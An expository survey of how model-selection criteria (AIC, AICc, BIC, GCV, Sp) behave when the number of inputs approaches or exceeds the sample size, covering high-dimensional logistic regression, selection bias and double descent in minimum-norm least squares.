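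In simulations by Tian and colleagues, BIC often selected the largest model, which had one input fewer than observations, even though BIC is known for selecting small models. When p = n − 1, the training error is σ²/n times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. BIC multiplies this error by n^((n−1)/n), which is close to n, so the product is below σ² in about two samples out of three. In large samples, a small correct model has a BIC value slightly above σ², so BIC usually selects the largest model over it.

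### AICc is exact for a different target

AICc's large factor does not come from a faulty approximation. Tian and colleagues trace the formula to Sugiura in 1978 and to Hurvich and Tsai in 1989. These statisticians calculated the gap in deviance exactly for a linear model that has normal noise and contains the truth. Let σ̂² = RSS/n be the maximum-likelihood estimate of the noise variance. For new responses at the training inputs, the expected deviance of the fitted model is

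n log(2πσ̂²) + [nσ² + ‖X(β̂ − β)‖²]/σ̂²,

while the training deviance is n log(2πσ̂²) + n. The logarithms cancel in the difference. Under normal noise β̂ and σ̂² are independent, the mean of ‖X(β̂ − β)‖² is pσ², and the mean of 1/σ̂² is n/(σ²(n − p − 2)). The expected gap is therefore

n(n + p)/(n − p − 2) − n = 2n(p + 1)/(n − p − 2).

AIC's penalty is 2(p + 1), which counts the noise variance as a parameter but omits the exact gap's factor of n/(n − p − 2). With 100 observations, the penalty for 10, 50 and 90 inputs is 22, 102 and 182, while the exact gap is 25, 212.5 and 2,275. For p = 1, half the exact gap equals 2n/(n − 3), the value for Kitagawa's normal model. AICc assumes normal data and falls well short of the gap Kitagawa found for Laplace data.

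AICc thus corrects the main fault of AIC in this range, the error from stopping the expansion too early. It fails as an estimate of random-X squared error because deviance also depends on the accuracy of the fitted noise variance. At γ = 0.9, that variance averages only a tenth of σ², while squared errors on new responses at the training inputs average 1.9σ², about 19 times what the fitted model implies. A normal distribution with such a small variance gives the new responses extremely low probability. The resulting enormous penalty is appropriate for an analyst who wants to use the whole predictive distribution, but far too large for one who only needs point predictions.

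Tian and colleagues derived RAICc, the counterpart of AICc for normally distributed random inputs, by an equally exact calculation. Accounting for new inputs in this way does not bring the criterion closer to squared error. On the squared-error scale, RAICc's factor in the proportional limit is e^(1/(1−γ)² − 1)(1 − γ)², which is 5.0 at γ = 0.5, compared with 1.85 for AICc. The difference between deviance and squared error therefore matters more here than the difference between fixed and random inputs.

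### What GCV and Sp guarantee

GCV and Sp have the right average, but a selection rule also needs the estimate for every candidate to be close to the truth. Leeb therefore bounded the probability of a large error for a criterion almost identical to both:

P(|estimate − random-X error| > ε) ≤ 4 exp[−n(1 − γ) Φ(ε(1 − γ)/(2σₘ²))], where Φ(x) = (x/(x + 1))²/8.

The bound falls exponentially with n, so it can cover a very large number of models at once. Suppose the estimate must be within 25 percent of the average random-X error, with a failure probability of at most 5 percent. For a single model with γ = 0.5, the bound requires about 5,700 observations. For a million such models, it requires about 24,000, only four times as many. At γ = 0.9, both requirements are five times as large. All of these numbers are conservative.

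For M candidate models whose largest ratio p/n is r, the resulting rate is

a = √(log(M + 1)/(n(1 − r)³)).

If a goes to zero, the largest error of GCV or Sp over all candidates is of order a in probability. The selected model's random-X error is then above the best candidate's by at most this order, and the criterion's minimum estimates the selected model's error to within the same order. These results hold uniformly over all coefficients, noise variances and input covariances that keep the response variance below a fixed bound. They don't require a correct model, sparse coefficients or weakly correlated inputs.

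The condition on a fails if r approaches one too quickly, since (1 − r)³ falls from 0.125 at r = 0.5 to 0.001 at r = 0.9. It also fails if an analyst considers all subsets of n inputs, because the logarithm of the number of subsets, 2ⁿ, is proportional to n. In a follow-up paper, *Conditional predictive inference post model selection*, Leeb (2009) showed that an analyst can also build prediction intervals after the selection in this setting. With high probability, these intervals have close to the intended coverage and are nearly as short as if the analyst had known the best model in advance.

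### Three simulations

Leeb tested these results in three simulations in which many inputs mattered and the standard deviation of the signal was five times that of the noise. One used 700 observations and 601 nested models with 0 to 600 inputs. The coefficients decreased roughly with their position, as if the analyst had some prior idea of which inputs were important. GCV stayed very close to the random-X error over the whole range, and its minimum was very near the true one. AIC, FPE, AICc and BIC each followed the random-X error multiplied by its own factor. AICc still selected a good model, which Leeb calls a coincidence, but BIC selected a poor one.

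The other two simulations used 1,300 observations and 1,000 inputs with nonzero coefficients, divided into 20 blocks of 50. Including or excluding each block gives 2²⁰ models, slightly more than a million. Leeb fitted only some of them, starting with all 20 blocks and repeatedly removing the block whose removal increased RSS least.

In the sparse version, a few groups of coefficients were large and the rest were small. GCV still estimated the random-X error reasonably well, and the model it selected performed almost as well as the best one. Its performance was also close to that of an ideal procedure that is given the order of the coefficients by size and chooses the best model in that order. AICc and BIC happened to select good models too.

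In the non-sparse version, no small model predicted well, and the model with all 1,000 inputs was best. AIC and FPE selected very good models, GCV did slightly worse, and AICc and BIC did poorly. AIC and FPE succeeded because their factors at p = 1,000 and n = 1,300 are 0.25 and 0.41, which strongly favours the largest models, and here the largest model was the right choice. The corresponding factors for BIC and AICc are about 13 and 44. Only GCV gave a reasonable indication of how well the models would predict.

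Leeb plotted one sample for each simulation and reports that repetitions gave essentially the same results. The results also hardly changed when the inputs or the noise followed an exponential or Bernoulli distribution instead of a normal one. But the inputs were always independent, so these checks do not cover heavy tails that affect many inputs at once, which is when the formula for the excess variance fails.

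### The bias from searching

GCV was less accurate in the two simulations with a million candidates and tended to underestimate the error of the larger models. Leeb attributes this to the greedy search. At each size, the search keeps the blocks that fit the training data best, which they do partly by fitting its noise. The selected model therefore has a lower RSS than a model with the same number of inputs specified in advance, but GCV uses the same p for both. GCV was also less accurate with smaller blocks, which give more candidates.

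Even without a greedy search, the lowest of many unbiased estimates is biased downwards. Tibshirani and Rosset (2016), in *Excess Optimism*, studied this bias for Cp-type criteria with fixed inputs and known noise variance. If there is no signal and the candidates are nested, the bias is at most 10 degrees of freedom, however many models the analyst compares. In average squared error, this is at most 20σ²/n, which goes to zero as n grows.

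A search over all subsets is much worse. Tibshirani and Rosset cite a rough calculation by Breiman for p uncorrelated inputs and no signal, in which the bias in the total squared error is 0.84pσ². Cp keeps an input if its squared standardized coefficient exceeds 2, which happens through noise alone for about 16 percent of useless inputs. The bias per observation is 0.84γσ², so it does not vanish when p grows in proportion to n.

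Cauchois, Ali and Duchi (2021), in *A comment and erratum on "Excess Optimism"*, found that Tibshirani and Rosset's general analysis of subset regression omits a term. The term is zero when there is no signal, so it doesn't affect the figures above. In the corrected result, if one of M candidates is a correct model with p inputs and p is at least of order log M, the bias is at most of order √(p log M) degrees of freedom. This bias is small compared with p when log M is small compared with p, so the main conclusion still holds.

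Ignoring the search over subsets can lead to a poor choice of model as well as a poor error estimate. In *On the Use of Information Criteria for Subset Selection*, Tian, Hurvich and Simonoff (2019) simulated best-subset selection with 200 observations and 180 uncorrelated inputs, of which six mattered. When the signal was strong, selecting by AICc based on the subset size gave a root mean squared error at the training inputs 392 percent higher than that of the best possible subset. Replacing the subset size with an estimate of the degrees of freedom that accounts for the search reduced this excess to 1 percent. The same replacement reduced the excess from 338 to 30 percent for Cp and from 206 percent to zero for BIC.

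Another approach corrects for the number of candidates directly. Baraud, Giraud and Huet (2009), in *Gaussian model selection with an unknown variance*, designed penalties that depend on both the sample size and the complexity of the whole collection of models. *Efficient estimation and correction of selection-induced bias with order statistics* (2023) reports that the bias from selecting the model with the best leave-one-out score is negligible for two models but can grow rapidly with the number of models when none is truly better. It proposes estimating this bias by modelling the distribution of score differences between candidates and applying order statistics, the theory of the largest and smallest values in a sample.

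### Later results on AICc

In simulations by Tian and colleagues with p up to n − 1, AICc and RAICc selected models that predicted better than those selected by Sp, GCV and leave-one-out cross-validation. AICc did better than Sp in every scenario of their main comparison of nested models with random inputs. This appears to contradict Leeb, but Tian and colleagues point out that Leeb did not consider p extremely close to n, where the criteria differ most.

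Near the threshold, the variability of GCV and Sp matters more than their lack of bias. For a correct model with p = n − 1, GCV equals nσ² times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom. Its mean is nσ², but it falls below σ² in 13 percent of samples of 40 and in 2.5 percent of samples of 1,000. Sp is undefined at p = n − 1. At p = n − 2, it falls below σ² in 2.5 percent of samples of 40 but only 0.1 percent of samples of 1,000. This fits the simulations, in which GCV, unlike Sp, sometimes led to drastic overfitting even with 1,000 observations. AICc avoids such overfitting because its penalty near the threshold is too large for a small RSS to offset.

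That protection helps when the best model is small but does harm when it needs most of the available inputs, as in Leeb's non-sparse simulation. Tian and colleagues found a small effect of the same kind. RAICc, which has the larger penalty, generally did slightly better than AICc, except in a setting with 40 observations, a strong signal and nonzero coefficients for every input, where models with many inputs could predict well. An analyst can reduce the conflict by excluding models very close to the threshold and using GCV or Sp on the rest, which is also what Leeb's guarantee requires.

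Matsuda (2022), in *Inadmissibility of the corrected Akaike information criterion*, notes that AICc has the lowest variance of any unbiased estimator of the expected deviance, but asks instead how well it estimates the deviance of the particular model fitted to the data. AICc is always at least as accurate as AIC here, since the two differ by a constant and only AICc is unbiased. But with one response, at least five inputs and p < n − 2, subtracting a suitable multiple of σ̂²/‖Xβ̂‖² from AICc gives a lower mean squared error whatever the true coefficients are. The gain is largest when the coefficients are close to zero.

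Matsuda compared the criteria on 1,000 samples of 20 observations each, using ten nested models of which the fifth was the smallest correct one. AIC selected the fifth model 352 times, AICc 460 times and the modified criterion 492 times. AIC selected the model with all ten inputs 145 times, and AICc never did. These results concern fixed inputs and a correct model, and Matsuda leaves new inputs, wrong models and high-dimensional settings to future work.

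## Logistic regression and the breakdown of the likelihood expansion

The quadratic expansion behind AIC is exact for least squares with a known noise variance, but only approximate for logistic regression. In logistic regression, AIC's penalty is already much too small at p/n = 0.3, and by p/n = 0.5, if not earlier, there is usually no finite maximum-likelihood estimate.

Logistic regression sets the log-odds of a "yes" to xᵀβ, so the probability of a "yes" is 1/(1 + e^(−xᵀβ)). An observation with fitted probability q contributes to the curvature of the log-likelihood with weight q(1 − q). This weight is 0.25 at q = 0.5 and about 0.01 at q = 0.99, so the curvature depends on the coefficients. With few parameters per observation, the estimated coefficients are close to the true ones, and the curvature is nearly the same at both. With many parameters per observation, the fitted probabilities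 are too close to 0 and 1, where the log-likelihood is much flatter.

### Wilks' theorem and AIC's penalty

Adding a variable to a model increases the maximized log-likelihood even if the variable is irrelevant. We call twice this increase the gain. By Wilks' theorem, the gain from adding k irrelevant variables approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k degrees of freedom when n is large and p is fixed.

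The theorem follows from the quadratic expansion behind AIC. The gain is approximately the squared coefficient times the curvature, and the coefficient's variance is the reciprocal of that curvature, so the gain is the square of a standard normal variable. For all p coefficients, the total gain over the true coefficients is a chi-square variable with mean p. This mean is the training half of AIC's penalty of 2p. *Finite-sample performance of the maximum likelihood estimator in logistic regression* (Chardon, Lerasle and Mourtada, 2024) gives the same classical limit for the other half, the increase in expected deviance on n new observations.

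AIC therefore adds a variable if its gain exceeds 2. According to Wilks' theorem, an irrelevant variable passes this test with probability 0.157.

### A chi-square multiplied by a factor

*The Likelihood Ratio Test in High-Dimensional Logistic Regression* (Sur, Chen and Candès, 2017) proved that the theorem fails under proportional asymptotics. The proof assumes normally distributed inputs and responses that are fair coin tosses independent of the inputs. If p/n tends to a value between 0 and 0.5, the gain from one variable tends to a chi-square variable multiplied by a factor above 1. The factor depends only on p/n and is about 1.5 at p/n = 0.3.

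They tested this in 400 simulated data sets with 4,000 observations and 1,200 inputs. Each data set gave 1,200 p-values, one for each coefficient, or 480,000 in total. Since no input mattered, 5 percent of the p-values should have been below 0.05, and so on. The simulations gave these shares:

| p-value below | Wilks' theorem | Bartlett correction | Rescaled chi-square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.1% | 6.96% | 5.01% |
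| 0.01 | 3.64% | 1.70% | 0.99% |
| 0.0001 | 0.158% | 0.034% | 0.010% |

The distortion is worst for the smallest p-values, which matter most to an analyst who tests thousands of variables at once. Values below 0.0001 occurred about 16 times as often as they should have.

The Bartlett correction, a standard small-sample adjustment, divides the gain by an estimate of its mean that includes terms of order 1/n. In this setting the estimate depends on the leverages, which are all close to p/n for normal inputs, and is about 1 + p/n. At p/n = 0.3, the correction divides by 1.3 when the right number is about 1.5, because this expansion also omits higher-order terms that matter.

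### How often AIC adds an irrelevant variable

Sur and colleagues do not discuss AIC, but the effect on AIC's rule for including a variable follows from their theorem. At p/n = 0.3, the gain is 1.5 times a chi-square variable, so it exceeds AIC's threshold of 2 when the chi-square variable exceeds 1.33. This happens with probability 0.248, compared with 0.157 classically. In the simulated setting, if the full model were compared with each model that omits one variable, AIC would favour keeping about 298 of the 1,200 irrelevant variables, instead of the classical 189.

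BIC's threshold for 4,000 observations is log 4,000, or 8.3. The probability that an irrelevant variable's likelihood-ratio statistic exceeds this threshold rises from 0.4 to 1.9 percent, a larger proportional increase than for AIC.

Raising AIC's threshold from 2 to 3 would restore the inclusion probability of 0.157 at this value of p/n, but it would not make AIC a good estimate of the deviance on new data, because the theorem covers only the gain on the training data.

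### The equations behind the factor

The gain from a single variable is still quadratic in the limit. Sur and colleagues expand the log-likelihood around the coefficients of the larger model. The linear term is zero because these coefficients maximize the likelihood, and the cubic term vanishes as n grows. The size of the quadratic term, however, differs from the classical case. For inputs with unit variance, the gain is approximately (p/b)β̂ⱼ², and √p·β̂ⱼ is approximately normal with variance τ², so the chi-square scaling factor is τ²/b.

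The numbers τ² and b solve two equations. An informal way to read them is to leave one observation out of the fit and then put it back. Let u be the log-odds that the model fitted without the observation assigns to the wrong response. With no signal, u is normal with mean zero and variance τ². Including the observation lowers these log-odds to v = u − bq, where q = 1/(1 + e^(−v)) is the probability that the model still assigns to the wrong response. The equations are

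(p/n)τ² = b² E[q²]

p/n = E[bq(1 − q)/(1 + bq(1 − q))].

The second equation is the counterpart of the rule for least squares that the leverages average p/n.

In classical theory, τ² and b both equal 4p/n, which is 1.2 at p/n = 0.3, and the factor is 1. Solving the equations numerically at the same ratio gives τ² ≈ 4.04 and b ≈ 2.67. The squared coefficient is therefore about 3.4 times its classical size on average, but the likelihood is flatter, so a coefficient of a given size produces less than half the classical gain. Together, these changes raise the factor from 1 to about 1.5.

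The same solution can be used to calculate the error in AIC's penalty, which Sur and colleagues do not report. The average deviance per observation is 2E[log(1 + eᵛ)] on the training data and 2E[log(1 + eᵘ)] on new data, or about 1.02 and 2.14. The true probabilities, which are all 0.5, would give 1.39 on both. Fitting therefore lowers the training deviance by 0.36, and estimation error raises the deviance on new data by 0.76. AIC's approximation puts each at 0.3, so its total correction is 0.6, little more than half the actual gap of 1.12. AICc's correction, derived for the normal linear model, would be 0.86. Most of AIC's shortfall comes from estimation error, as with least squares at new inputs. Approximate leave-one-out cross-validation can estimate the deviance on new data without a formula for the gap.

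### Separable data

The equations have a solution only if the maximum-likelihood estimate exists. Candès and Sur (2018), in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate*, recall that it exists only if the "yes" and "no" observations overlap, meaning that no hyperplane separates them. If a hyperplane separates them, scaling up its coefficients moves every fitted probability towards the observed response, so the likelihood keeps increasing and has no maximum at finite coefficients.

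With no signal and inputs in general position, the probability of separation has an exact formula that goes back to Cover in the 1960s. *Beyond Modern Asymptotics for Log-Likelihood Ratios in Logistic Regression* (Chardon, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses Cover's count of the ways a hyperplane through the origin can divide n points. Dividing that count by the 2ⁿ possible sets of responses gives the probability of separation, which equals the probability of fewer than p heads in n − 1 tosses of a fair coin. With 100 observations, it is about 2 percent for 40 inputs, exactly 50 percent for 50 and about 98 percent for 60. In large samples, the estimate exists if p/n is below 0.5 and does not exist if p/n is above it.

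Separable data are the classification counterpart of interpolation. The model can fit even the noise, bringing the training deviance arbitrarily close to zero. This can happen with p < n because a classifier only has to put n points on the correct sides of a hyperplane, whereas least squares needs p = n to match n arbitrary numbers. Once several models separate the data, AIC ranks them only by their number of parameters. The deviance on new data grows without limit as the coefficients grow, because the model assigns some new responses probabilities that approach zero. These probabilities are useless, even though the separating hyperplane may still classify most new observations correctly.

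Candès and Sur extended the threshold to responses that depend on the inputs. A stronger signal makes separation easier, so the threshold falls towards zero as the signal grows. Unequal classes also lower it. If 90 percent of the responses are "yes" and the inputs are irrelevant, the threshold is p/n = 0.255. In simulations with 4,000 observations and 50 repetitions at each setting, the estimate always existed when p/n was below 0.24 and never existed when it was above 0.28.

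### Inflated coefficients and understated standard errors

When the inputs do affect the response, the estimated coefficients are also biased away from zero. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 observations with 800 independent normal inputs. The true log-odds had a variance of 5, so most true probabilities were between 0.01 and 0.99. The estimates were centred on about 1.5 times the true coefficients. For irrelevant inputs, the standard deviation of the estimates was about 4.75, while classical theory predicted 2.66. Standard errors from ordinary software were higher than the classical value, but for a typical irrelevant input they stayed below 4.5 in all 10,000 samples.

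The inflation makes predictions overconfident. If the true log-odds are 2 (a probability of 0.88), the fitted log-odds are centred on 3 (a probability of 0.95), with a standard deviation of about 2.1.

Three unknowns now describe the limit: the inflation of the coefficients, their standard deviation, and a curvature term that plays the role of b. They solve three equations that depend only on p/n and the variance of the true log-odds, not on the individual coefficients. The table gives the results for inputs with variance 1/n. The last row, the factor at p/n = 0.2, and the standard deviations at p/n = 0.3 are derived from the published results.

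| | p/n = 0.1, signal variance 5 | p/n = 0.2, signal variance 5 | p/n = 0.3, no signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation of coefficients | 1.17 | 1.50 | none |
| Classical standard deviation, irrelevant input | 2.66 | 2.66 | 2.00 |
| Actual standard deviation, irrelevant input | 3.35 | 4.74 | 3.67 |
| Factor on the chi-square | 1.17 | about 1.48 | about 1.5 |
| Probability that AIC adds an irrelevant variable | 0.190 | about 0.25 | 0.248 |

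AIC's inclusion rule is about as distorted at p/n = 0.2 with this signal as it is at p/n = 0.3 with no signal. The first column also casts doubt on the common advice that ten observations per variable are enough.

To apply the correction, an analyst has to know the signal strength. Sur and Candès estimate it from the separation threshold. They draw smaller and smaller subsamples until about half are separable, then look up the signal strength that would put the threshold at that ratio of inputs to observations. In the example with 800 inputs, this gave an estimated inflation of 1.511, compared with a theoretical 1.499. Dividing the coefficients by the estimate removed most of the overconfidence.

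The theory assumes normal inputs, but its predictions were also accurate for simulated genetic data in which each input was 0, 1 or 2. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (Zhao, Sur and Candès, 2020) extended the theory to correlated normal inputs. The inflation and the factor on the chi-square stay the same, because a linear transformation of the inputs does not change the fitted probabilities. The standard deviation of each coefficient is divided by the standard deviation of its input conditional on the other inputs.

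### When the classical approximation is good enough

The answer depends on how many coefficients the analyst tests at once. For a single irrelevant variable, the factor tends to 1 whenever p/n tends to zero. Without a signal, it is approximately 1 + p/n when p/n is small. At p/n = 0.05, AIC would add an irrelevant variable with probability 0.168 instead of 0.157, a difference too small to worry most analysts.

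A joint test of all p coefficients is more demanding. In their 2026 paper, Chardon and colleagues prove that with normal inputs and no signal, the chi-square approximation to the total gain holds if and only if p^(3/2)/n tends to zero. Portnoy showed in 1988 that this condition is sufficient in a related class of models. Carrying the expansion in the 2026 proof one term further suggests where the exponent comes from. The average gain exceeds p by about p²/(2n), and the standard deviation of the chi-square variable is √(2p), so the excess is negligible by comparison only if p^(3/2) is small relative to n. With 4,000 observations and 100 inputs, the excess is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 14. With the same number of observations and 1,200 inputs, the equations of Sur and colleagues give an average total gain near 1,450, about five standard deviations above the classical mean of 1,200.

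He, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *On the Phase Transition of Wilk's Phenomenon*, found the same exponent for a test of the mean of p normally distributed variables. They also derived the leading term of the error, which implies that with 100 observations, a nominal 5 percent test has a false-positive rate of about 5.6 percent for 5 variables and 8.6 percent for 20. The Bartlett correction relaxes their condition from p small relative to n^(2/3) to p small relative to n^(4/5), so it helps at moderate dimensions but fails when p is proportional to n.

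All these conditions assume well-behaved inputs. For arbitrary fixed inputs and at least three coefficients, Chardon and colleagues show that high quantiles of the total gain can exceed the chi-square values by a factor of order 1 + log(n/p), which grows as p/n shrinks. The worst cases they construct combine unusual inputs with many observations whose responses are almost certain, which leaves very little curvature in some directions. For normal inputs, the extra factor disappears for any true coefficients, provided that n is at least of order p.

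### Beyond the separation threshold

A penalty on the likelihood can keep the estimates finite when the data are separable. Sterzinger and Kosmidis (2023), in *Diaconis-Ylvisaker prior penalized likelihood for p/n → κ ∈ (0,1) logistic regression*, analyse a penalty that analysts can apply with ordinary software by moving the responses towards 0.5. One of their simulations uses a setting proposed by Rigon and Aliverti (2023), which at p/n = 0.3 replaces responses of 1 with 0.885 and responses of 0 with 0.115. Because no response is then exactly 0 or 1, infinite coefficients cannot be optimal.

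The penalized estimates are not reliable without rescaling. Well beyond the threshold, they were so close to zero that they were practically useless for recovering the true coefficients. A system of equations like the one for maximum likelihood gives the rescaling factor, and the rescaled estimates recovered the true coefficients in the simulations. Sterzinger and Kosmidis also derive a rescaled chi-square for the penalized gain and supply a step missing from Sur and Candès's proof. The method in that proof required smooth functions, but yes-or-no responses jump between two values.

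These proofs cover models with no intercept or a negligible one, but most logistic regressions in practice include an intercept. Sterzinger (2026), in *Proportional-limit asymptotics for Diaconis–Ylvisaker-penalised logistic regression with fitted intercept*, proves the corresponding limit for penalized estimates with an intercept. The fitted intercept generally converges to a value other than the true one, so it needs its own correction. Sterzinger also identifies a candidate factor for rescaling the penalized gain, but the proof that the rescaled gain follows a chi-square distribution is incomplete. The theorem does not formally cover unpenalized maximum likelihood, for which Zhao and colleagues had conjectured the same behaviour.

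## Least squares with more parameters than observations

When p exceeds n, least squares usually means the minimum-norm solution. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, point out that gradient descent reaches this solution if all coefficients start at zero. Each step adds a combination of the training input vectors to the coefficients, and the minimum-norm solution is the only exact fit of that form. Its error at new inputs has a simple formula.

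### The error on both sides of the threshold

Suppose the inputs are isotropic, which here means independent with mean zero and variance one, and the linear model is correct. Let r² be the squared length of the true coefficient vector, which is also the variance of the signal. The excess error is the random-X error minus the noise variance σ². Hastie and colleagues show that in proportional asymptotics it tends to

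σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1,

r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

Below the threshold, the excess error consists entirely of variance. It is the estimation error at new inputs that Cp understates.

Above the threshold, the term r²(1 − 1/γ) is squared bias. The n training input vectors span only n of the p dimensions, and the minimum-norm solution lies in that span. For isotropic inputs, the span is a random n-dimensional subspace that contains, on average, a fraction n/p = 1/γ of the squared length of the true coefficient vector. The fit misses the rest, even if the responses contain no noise.

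The term σ²/(γ − 1) is the variance caused by noise in the responses. It falls as γ grows because the fit can spread the same responses over more coefficients and keep each smaller. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the expected squared length of the fitted coefficients is 14.5 at γ = 1.1, 3.5 at γ = 2 and 0.6 at γ = 10.

For the same r² and σ², a model with twice as many inputs as observations has a squared bias of 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 and a variance of 1/(2 − 1) = 1. Its excess error is 3.5, and its total error at new inputs is 4.5. Other ratios give these values:

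| γ = p/n | Squared bias | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.45 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 |
| 3 | 3.33 | 0.5 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.61 |

Always predicting zero would give an excess error of r² = 5. Beyond the threshold, the minimum-norm fit beats this once γ exceeds 1.25. Its excess error is lowest at γ ≈ 1.81, where it is 3.47. As γ grows further, the fitted coefficients shrink towards zero and the excess error rises towards 5. If the signal variance is no larger than the noise variance, the minimum-norm fit is worse than predicting zero at every γ above one.

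### Why the peak is at p = n

The variance depends on how much the training inputs vary in each direction. Each singular value s of the input matrix X measures this variation along one direction and equals the square root of the sum of the training inputs' squared components in that direction. Least squares divides by s to estimate the coefficient in that direction, so the noise in the coefficient has variance σ²/s². For isotropic inputs, the total variance at a new input is σ² times the sum of 1/s² over the nonzero singular values, so a single very small singular value can dominate the error.

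With 100 observations of normal inputs, the smallest singular value is about 2.9 for 50 inputs and 4.1 for 200. For 100 inputs it is usually below 0.1, so the fit multiplies the noise in the corresponding direction more than tenfold. *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon* (2023) proves a version of this pattern for any input matrix. Adding an input can never raise the smallest singular value while p < n and can never lower it once p ≥ n, so the value is lowest at p = n.

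*Two Models of Double Descent for Weak Features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) gives the exact error for normal inputs at any sample size. If the linear model is correct, the variance above the threshold is σ²n/(p − n − 1). The derivation resembles the one for fewer inputs than observations, with rows and columns exchanged. The variance now depends on how closely the input vectors of the other n − 1 observations can reproduce the input vector of a given observation. The expected error is infinite for p = n − 1, n and n + 1.

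The exact formulas also imply that more data can make a fixed model worse. For a model with 100 inputs, r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the expected excess error is 4.3 with 20 observations, 3.5 with 50, 10.5 with 90 and 1.0 with 200. Going from 50 to 90 observations lowers the squared bias from 2.5 to 0.5 but raises the variance from 1 to 10.

### When adding inputs helps

In the table of excess errors, the model always contains all the relevant inputs, so a larger γ means a problem with more of them. When an analyst instead adds inputs to a model, the ones still missing act as noise. Belkin and colleagues work this out for 40 observations and 100 independent normal inputs, with a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.04. If the analyst adds inputs in random order, the formula gives an expected error of 1.04 with no inputs and 1.72 with 20. The error is infinite from 39 to 41 inputs, then falls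 to its lowest value, 0.67, with all 100.

The result changes if the analyst knows which inputs matter. Belkin and colleagues also consider squared coefficients that fall off as 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, with the inputs that have the largest coefficients added first. The formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12 with 14 inputs. The model with all 100 inputs still has an error of 0.67, since the order makes no difference once every input is included. In this example, a very large model is the best choice only for an analyst who cannot tell which inputs are useful.

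Correlated inputs can increase the advantage of large models. Hastie and colleagues study a case in which a few hidden variables determine the signal and every input is a noisy measurement of them, so each new input adds information about those variables. For natural choices of the settings, the error falls throughout the range above the threshold and is lowest as γ goes to infinity. They also prove that inputs produced by a random one-layer neural network can give the same limiting error as normally distributed inputs, so the formulas can apply beyond linear mixtures of independent variables.

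### The experiments that made double descent known

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) introduced the term "double descent" in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*. Their main example used 10,000 images of handwritten digits from MNIST. They transformed each image into N random features, each a wave with a randomly drawn frequency, and fitted a linear model to the features, using the minimum-norm solution when N exceeded 10,000. The test error peaked at N = 10,000, where the model could not classify new digits. With many more features, the model was more accurate than the best one with N below 10,000.

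They found a similar curve for a neural network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits. The threshold was near 40,000 parameters, or about 50 hidden units, because the network had to match ten outputs for each image. They explained the curve by arguing that a larger set of features contains smoother functions that fit the data, and that choosing a fit with a small norm favours these functions. In an illustration with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm of the fit from about 695 to 159.

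Nakkiran and colleagues then prominently studied double descent in deep networks, according to *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025), which shows the pattern in both an 18-layer network and a linear model. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, note that Nakkiran and colleagues also found double descent as the number of passes through the training data grows. Curth and colleagues cite a historical note that traces the phenomenon in minimum-norm regression to work by Vallet and colleagues in 1989, before it was called double descent.

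*Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) observes that the peak generally does not appear in practice when researchers compare language models of increasing size. The paper suggests that regularization, including stopping training early, may be the reason.

### Why classical corrections cannot rank interpolating models

Including the noise, the minimum-norm fits with γ = 1.1 and γ = 2 have errors of 11.45 and 4.5 at new inputs. But Cp with the known noise variance gives 2σ² = 2 for both, which is the fixed-X error of any interpolating model. In a simulation by Curth with 100 observations, only the error at new inputs, not the fixed-X error, had a peak and a second descent.

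Replacing the degrees of freedom with the parameter count makes the correction worse. The penalty 2σ²p/n is 2.2 for the model with γ = 1.1 and 4 for the model with γ = 2, so the formula ranks the first model higher, although its error is larger. Among interpolating models, the formula always selects the smallest, which is closest to the peak.

If the noise variance is unknown, AIC and BIC contain the logarithm of the training error, which is minus infinity for an interpolating model. No finite penalty can offset this, so both criteria rank every interpolating model above every model that leaves residuals, and all interpolating models tie. The fitted normal distribution has zero variance, so its density is infinite at each training response and zero at any new response that differs from the prediction. The deviance on new data is therefore plus infinity. AICc's penalty does not solve the problem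 either, because its denominator, n − p − 2, is negative once p exceeds n − 2.

### Degrees of freedom for new inputs

Luan, Lee and Zhu (2021), in *Predictive Model Degrees of Freedom in Linear Regression*, start from this failure and measure complexity at new inputs instead. They consider methods whose prediction at a new input x₀ is a weighted sum of the training responses, with weights h(x₀) that depend only on the inputs. The variance of such a prediction is σ²‖h(x₀)‖², where ‖h(x₀)‖² is the sum of the squared weights. For an interpolating model, Luan and colleagues define the degrees of freedom as

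n/2 + (n/2) E‖h(x₀)‖².

This quantity differs between models that all fit the training data exactly. With a single input, a model that predicts the response of the nearest training point gives that response a weight of 1 and the others 0, so its degrees of freedom equal n. Drawing straight lines between neighbouring points averages two responses at most new inputs, which lowers the degrees of freedom to about 0.83n. Smooth interpolating curves made of high-degree polynomials can have more degrees of freedom, because the weights include large positive and negative values. With 21 equally spaced points, Luan and colleagues find 0.93n for degree 3 and 1.62n for degree 11.

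Patil and colleagues extend the idea to any prediction method. They compare the method's random-X gap with that of ordinary least squares on d normally distributed inputs, where the linear model is correct and the noise variance is the same. The method's random-X degrees of freedom are the value of d at which the two gaps are equal. Likewise, its classical fixed-X degrees of freedom are the number of inputs at which least squares has the same fixed-X gap.

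In large samples the calculation is short. Let x be the method's gap divided by σ², and let u = d/n. The reference model's gap, divided by σ², is u + u/(1 − u). Setting this equal to x gives the quadratic equation u² − (2 + x)u + x = 0, whose solution between 0 and 1 is

ω(x) = 1 + x/2 − √(1 + x²/4).

The random-X degrees of freedom are then n·ω(x). They cannot exceed n − 1, because the reference model's gap becomes infinite at that value.

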